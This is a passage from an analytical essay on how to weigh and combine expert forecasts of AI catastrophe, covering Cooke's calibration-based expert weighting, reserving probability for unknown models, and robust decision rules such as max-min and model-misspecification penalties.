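Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score than forecasts of AI's progress, because the outcome comes too late to use in setting weights. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

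An equal-weight average of the two medians is 1.7%. Giving the superforecasters 90% of the weight makes it 0.6%, and giving the experts 90% makes it 2.7%. Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to choose between these weights, because anyone alive to update them would have observed humanity's survival, which both groups considered very likely. If the groups started with equal weights, Bayes' rule would then raise the superforecasters' weight to only 50.7%.

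Part of the gap concerns timelines. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk.

The organisers could score long-range forecasts without knowing the outcomes by using *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this had a median forecast of 0.088% for AI extinction, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. But reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI. The superforecasters' record on AI is no better guide, since they underestimated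 its near-term progress.

### Weighting experts by calibration questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model" scores experts on questions other than the one of interest. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Each expert also answers *calibration questions* from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest.

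The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that someone whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. With $n$ questions, it is approximately

$$1 - F\left(2n \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the expected share of true values in range $i$, $s_i$ is the actual share and $F$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst multiplies this by a measure of *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to the product.

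Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The counts of true values in expert A's four ranges are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives A a statistical accuracy of 0.83. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives B 0.002. Even if B's answers are three times as informative, A gets more than 99% of the weight. The weights can therefore concentrate on one expert, much as posterior weights concentrate on one model.

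Researchers have used the method for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) applied it to the melting of polar ice, which physical models still predict poorly. Their 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions included rises of more than two metres, and they recommend that planners consider a rise that large. With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution by 2200 was 7.5 metres.

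### The dispute over equal weights

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in total. They set the weights using 80% of each study's questions, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over all such splits. Cooke's weights got the better combined score (accuracy multiplied by informativeness) in 42 of the 49 studies.

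The gain came from narrower ranges. Average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly accurate forecaster. Accepting lower statistical accuracy for narrower ranges may make sense for many engineering problems, but it is less attractive when the main danger is an outcome outside the range.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether Cooke's weights work out of sample. He left out one calibration question at a time and found that they won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the questions in half and reported 20 wins in 26 tests. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng also left out one question at a time in two later analyses, and found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies in the first but none across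 40 in the second.

Cooke argues that testing his weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. Weights based on likelihood are then equal, and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight and raises the forecast for heads to 68%, so the missing tail gets only 32%. If a head is left out instead, it also gets only 32%.

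The objection is correct, but equal weights would still be better than learned weights in this example. Leaving out one toss makes learned weights appear to worsen the log score by 0.45 per toss compared with equal weights. On a fresh toss of a fair coin, they would actually worsen it by 0.07 on average, so the test exaggerates the loss more than sixfold.

The favourable studies also mostly use the method's own combined score. On a simpler measure, the distance from the forecast median to the truth, the typical error was about 13% larger with equal weights than with the best version of Cooke's weights. Combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians improved accuracy more than the choice of weights did, and it helps with equal weights too.

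Cooke and colleagues have better evidence that experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. If the experts were equally skilled, the real panels should have scored about the same as the shuffled ones. Instead, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the shuffled median in 42 of the 49 studies. The usual argument for equal weights is that estimation error outweighs small differences in skill, and that argument is weaker when the differences are this large.

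Even so, the weights for a particular panel can be unstable. The ice-sheet data covered 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible group of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were used.

For AI catastrophe, the harder problem is finding suitable calibration questions. Glaciologists can be asked about measured quantities from the field they are forecasting. AI experts could be asked about benchmarks or investment, but those questions raise the same doubts as any other proxy outcome. The choice of questions could also matter a lot. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values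 fell within the ice-sheet experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

### Reserving probability for unknown models

No method of weighting the available forecasts allows for the possibility that all of them are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

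$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues developed the rule partly to assess the claim that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth.

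The correction matters most for tiny probabilities when flaws are rare. It can also matter for larger ones when a serious flaw is quite likely, as it is with AI models. Suppose that after weighting, the available models give a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. We let them keep 70% of the probability and reserve 30% for models nobody has thought of, under which the chance is 20%. The overall chance is then

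$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 9.5\%.$$

Almost two thirds of this comes from the unknown models. The table shows how the total changes with the two guesses.

| Probability reserved | 1% chance if the models are wrong | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Reserving probability can therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that when an argument implies a risk of one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher.

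To make the guesses easier, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its theory, model and calculations. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations have a 97% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 70% chance of being sound. Past errors give some guidance on calculations. Ord and colleagues suggest about a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, based partly on the rate of dosing errors in hospitals. No comparable record exists for theories of transformative AI.

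They admit that accurate values for the formula will rarely be available. Neither formal method can supply them for an unspecified model. Such a model gives no probability to any data, so Bayes' rule cannot update its weight, and it makes no forecasts for stacking to score. Brendan Halstead used judgement to make this kind of adjustment when he applied a cut for unknown errors.

### Ordinary scores and rare disasters

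If a disaster has never happened, weights learned from ordinary outcomes may be of little use for estimating its probability. Suppose the real chance is 1% a year and a model puts it at 0.1%. On average, that error lowers the model's log score by only 0.014 a year. Forecasting 60% for an event with a 50% chance lowers the score by an average of 0.020, so in a combined score a moderate error about an everyday event can outweigh a tenfold error about a disaster.

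The error with the smaller effect on log score could cost much more money. If a precaution costs $1 million a year and prevents a loss of $300 million, it is worth buying when the annual chance of disaster is above 0.33%. Someone who trusted the 0.1% forecast would not buy it, at an average net cost of $2 million a year.

A longer record might not reveal the mistake. If the real annual rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance of no disaster in 50 years. After such a record, posterior odds would favour the 0.1% model by about 1.6 to 1, and stacking would give it all the weight. A single disaster would move all the stacking weight to the 1% model. In Geweke and Amisano's artificial example, the best pool kept a poor model that covered unusual outcomes, but those outcomes occurred regularly in the record.

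Nane and Cooke show that a good log score does not guarantee that the probabilities are right. In their example, two forecasters each give a daily chance of rain for 1,000 days, using ten values from 5% to 95% on 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each value below 50% and on 99% at each value above. The second has the better average log score, −0.32 compared with −0.50, because the second's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones better.

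Anyone with the second forecaster's record could learn that "45%" means 1% and correct for it. Nobody can make that correction for a disaster that has never happened, because there is no record to learn from. Cooke's score has a similar limit, because it uses only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Two experts who agree on all three would get the same score even if they differed a hundredfold on the chance of a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

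Models can also underestimate the risk of disaster by treating its causes as independent. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a follow-up to the ice-sheet study, warns that ignoring dependence can understate extremes. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail and each has a 5% chance of failing, the risk is 0.0125% if the failures are independent and 5% if they always happen together. Experience with each safeguard separately would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

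### Plans that work under every model

A planner may not need to settle the weights if one plan does well under all the models. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts said how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction risk. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these threats, superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI.

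Suppose a company can release a powerful AI system now or add a safeguard first. On a scale from 0 to 100, an immediate release is worth 100 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is. With the safeguard, these values are 92 and 80. The table gives each plan's average value under three models.

| Plan | 1% chance of disaster | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 99 | 95 | 80 |
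| Add the safeguard | 91.9 | 91.4 | 89.6 |

If the company wants an average of at least 85 under every model, only the safeguard qualifies. Under the *max-min* rule, the company picks the plan with the best worst case, which is again the safeguard, by 89.6 to 80. Adding copies of a model doesn't change this choice, because only the lowest value matters, but a single extreme model can determine it. Without the 20% model, the max-min choice would be to release now.

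This would let anyone block a plan by inventing a model in which it ends the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection to taking tiny probabilities of enormous harm seriously, known as Pascal's mugging, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is a reason to include models that serious forecasters defend, but it doesn't provide a rule for which models to exclude.

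Sarma and colleagues apply a similar approach to policy. They recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. Other policies, including strict near-term safety rules, make sense only if it arrives soon. For these, they suggest deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a review, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that preparing too early has drawbacks, including regulation that favours large companies over new ones.

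Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that persistent disagreement among informed people is a reason to plan for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, which may not happen until it is too late to prepare.

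Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. Even if an early arrival made the book worthless, writing it would be better than a project with immediate results if the book's effect would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as large. If the chance were one in two, the book would need more than twice the effect.

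Ord still uses probabilities here, but the decision doesn't require precise ones. Neither does the company's decision about the safeguard. The safeguard is the better choice on average whenever the chance of disaster is above 9.1%, so the company only needs to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

### A penalty for moving away from the models

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the max-min rule to planners who think every model on their list is wrong. The planner also considers distributions that no model proposes, but takes them less seriously the further they are from the nearest model. In its main form, the value of a plan $f$ is

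$$V(f) = \min_{p} \left\{ \mathrm{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(p, q) \right\}.$$

Here $Q$ is the list of models, $p$ is any probability distribution over the outcomes, and $u(f)$ is the value of the plan's result. The formula evaluates the plan under the distribution that gives the lowest sum of the plan's expected value and a penalty for distance from the nearest model. A small $\lambda$ puts only a small penalty on distant distributions, so it represents a strong fear that the models are wrong. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary max-min rule.

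The planner does not have to search through every distribution, because the formula simplifies to

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q} \left\{ -\lambda \ln \mathrm{E}_q\left[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\right] \right\}.$$

The table applies this to the company's choice with only the 1% and 5% models on the list.

| λ | Release now | Add the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (max-min) | 95.0 | 91.4 |
| 200 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
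| 100 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| 50 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
| 20 | 57.5 | 91.2 |

When $\lambda$ is 50, the worst case for an immediate release is a 28% chance of disaster. The plan's average value would then be 72, and the penalty for moving from 5% to 28% adds 14, bringing the total to 86. The safeguard's value hardly changes because its results are similar with or without a disaster. The criterion therefore favours plans that don't depend heavily on the models being right, even if another plan does better under every model on the list.

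This form of the criterion cannot protect against an event to which every model gives zero probability, because the penalty for considering that event is infinite, however small $\lambda$ is. It can protect against a "Big Surprise" of the kind Thompson and Smith describe only if at least one model gives it a nonzero probability.

### Hidden weights

One objection is that these methods still require judgments that act like weights. Leaving a model off the list gives it no influence, while under max-min the most pessimistic model on the list can determine the decision by itself. The company's choice of 85 as its minimum also matters, because both plans would qualify with a minimum of 80 and neither would with 90.

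Choosing $\lambda$ raises the same problem. The company's decision changes when $\lambda$ is about 92, and no data on AI disasters can show whether the right value is higher or lower. The right value also depends on the scale used to rate outcomes. If the company rated them from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, it would need to multiply $\lambda$ by ten to get the same decision.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that adding models can never raise the value of the best plan if the penalty stays fixed. But they acknowledge that a longer list of models might reduce the fear that all of them are wrong, which would justify a larger $\lambda$. Adding models could then raise that value.

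The planner's best reply is to vary these choices and see whether the decision changes. If the safeguard is the best option under every reasonable list and penalty, people don't need to agree on which list or penalty to use. Otherwise, the planner at least learns which judgement matters. Finding where the decision changes is also easier than defending an exact set of weights, and it can show people who disagree about the probabilities that they support the same plan.

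This reply is weaker when the decision is close. In the earlier example, reserving 30% of the probability for unknown models gave a 9.5% chance of disaster, just above the 9.1% at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile. Reserving 25% would have given 8.75%, and the company would have released the system immediately. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues, when a choice cannot be avoided, we have to use rough and contested probabilities.
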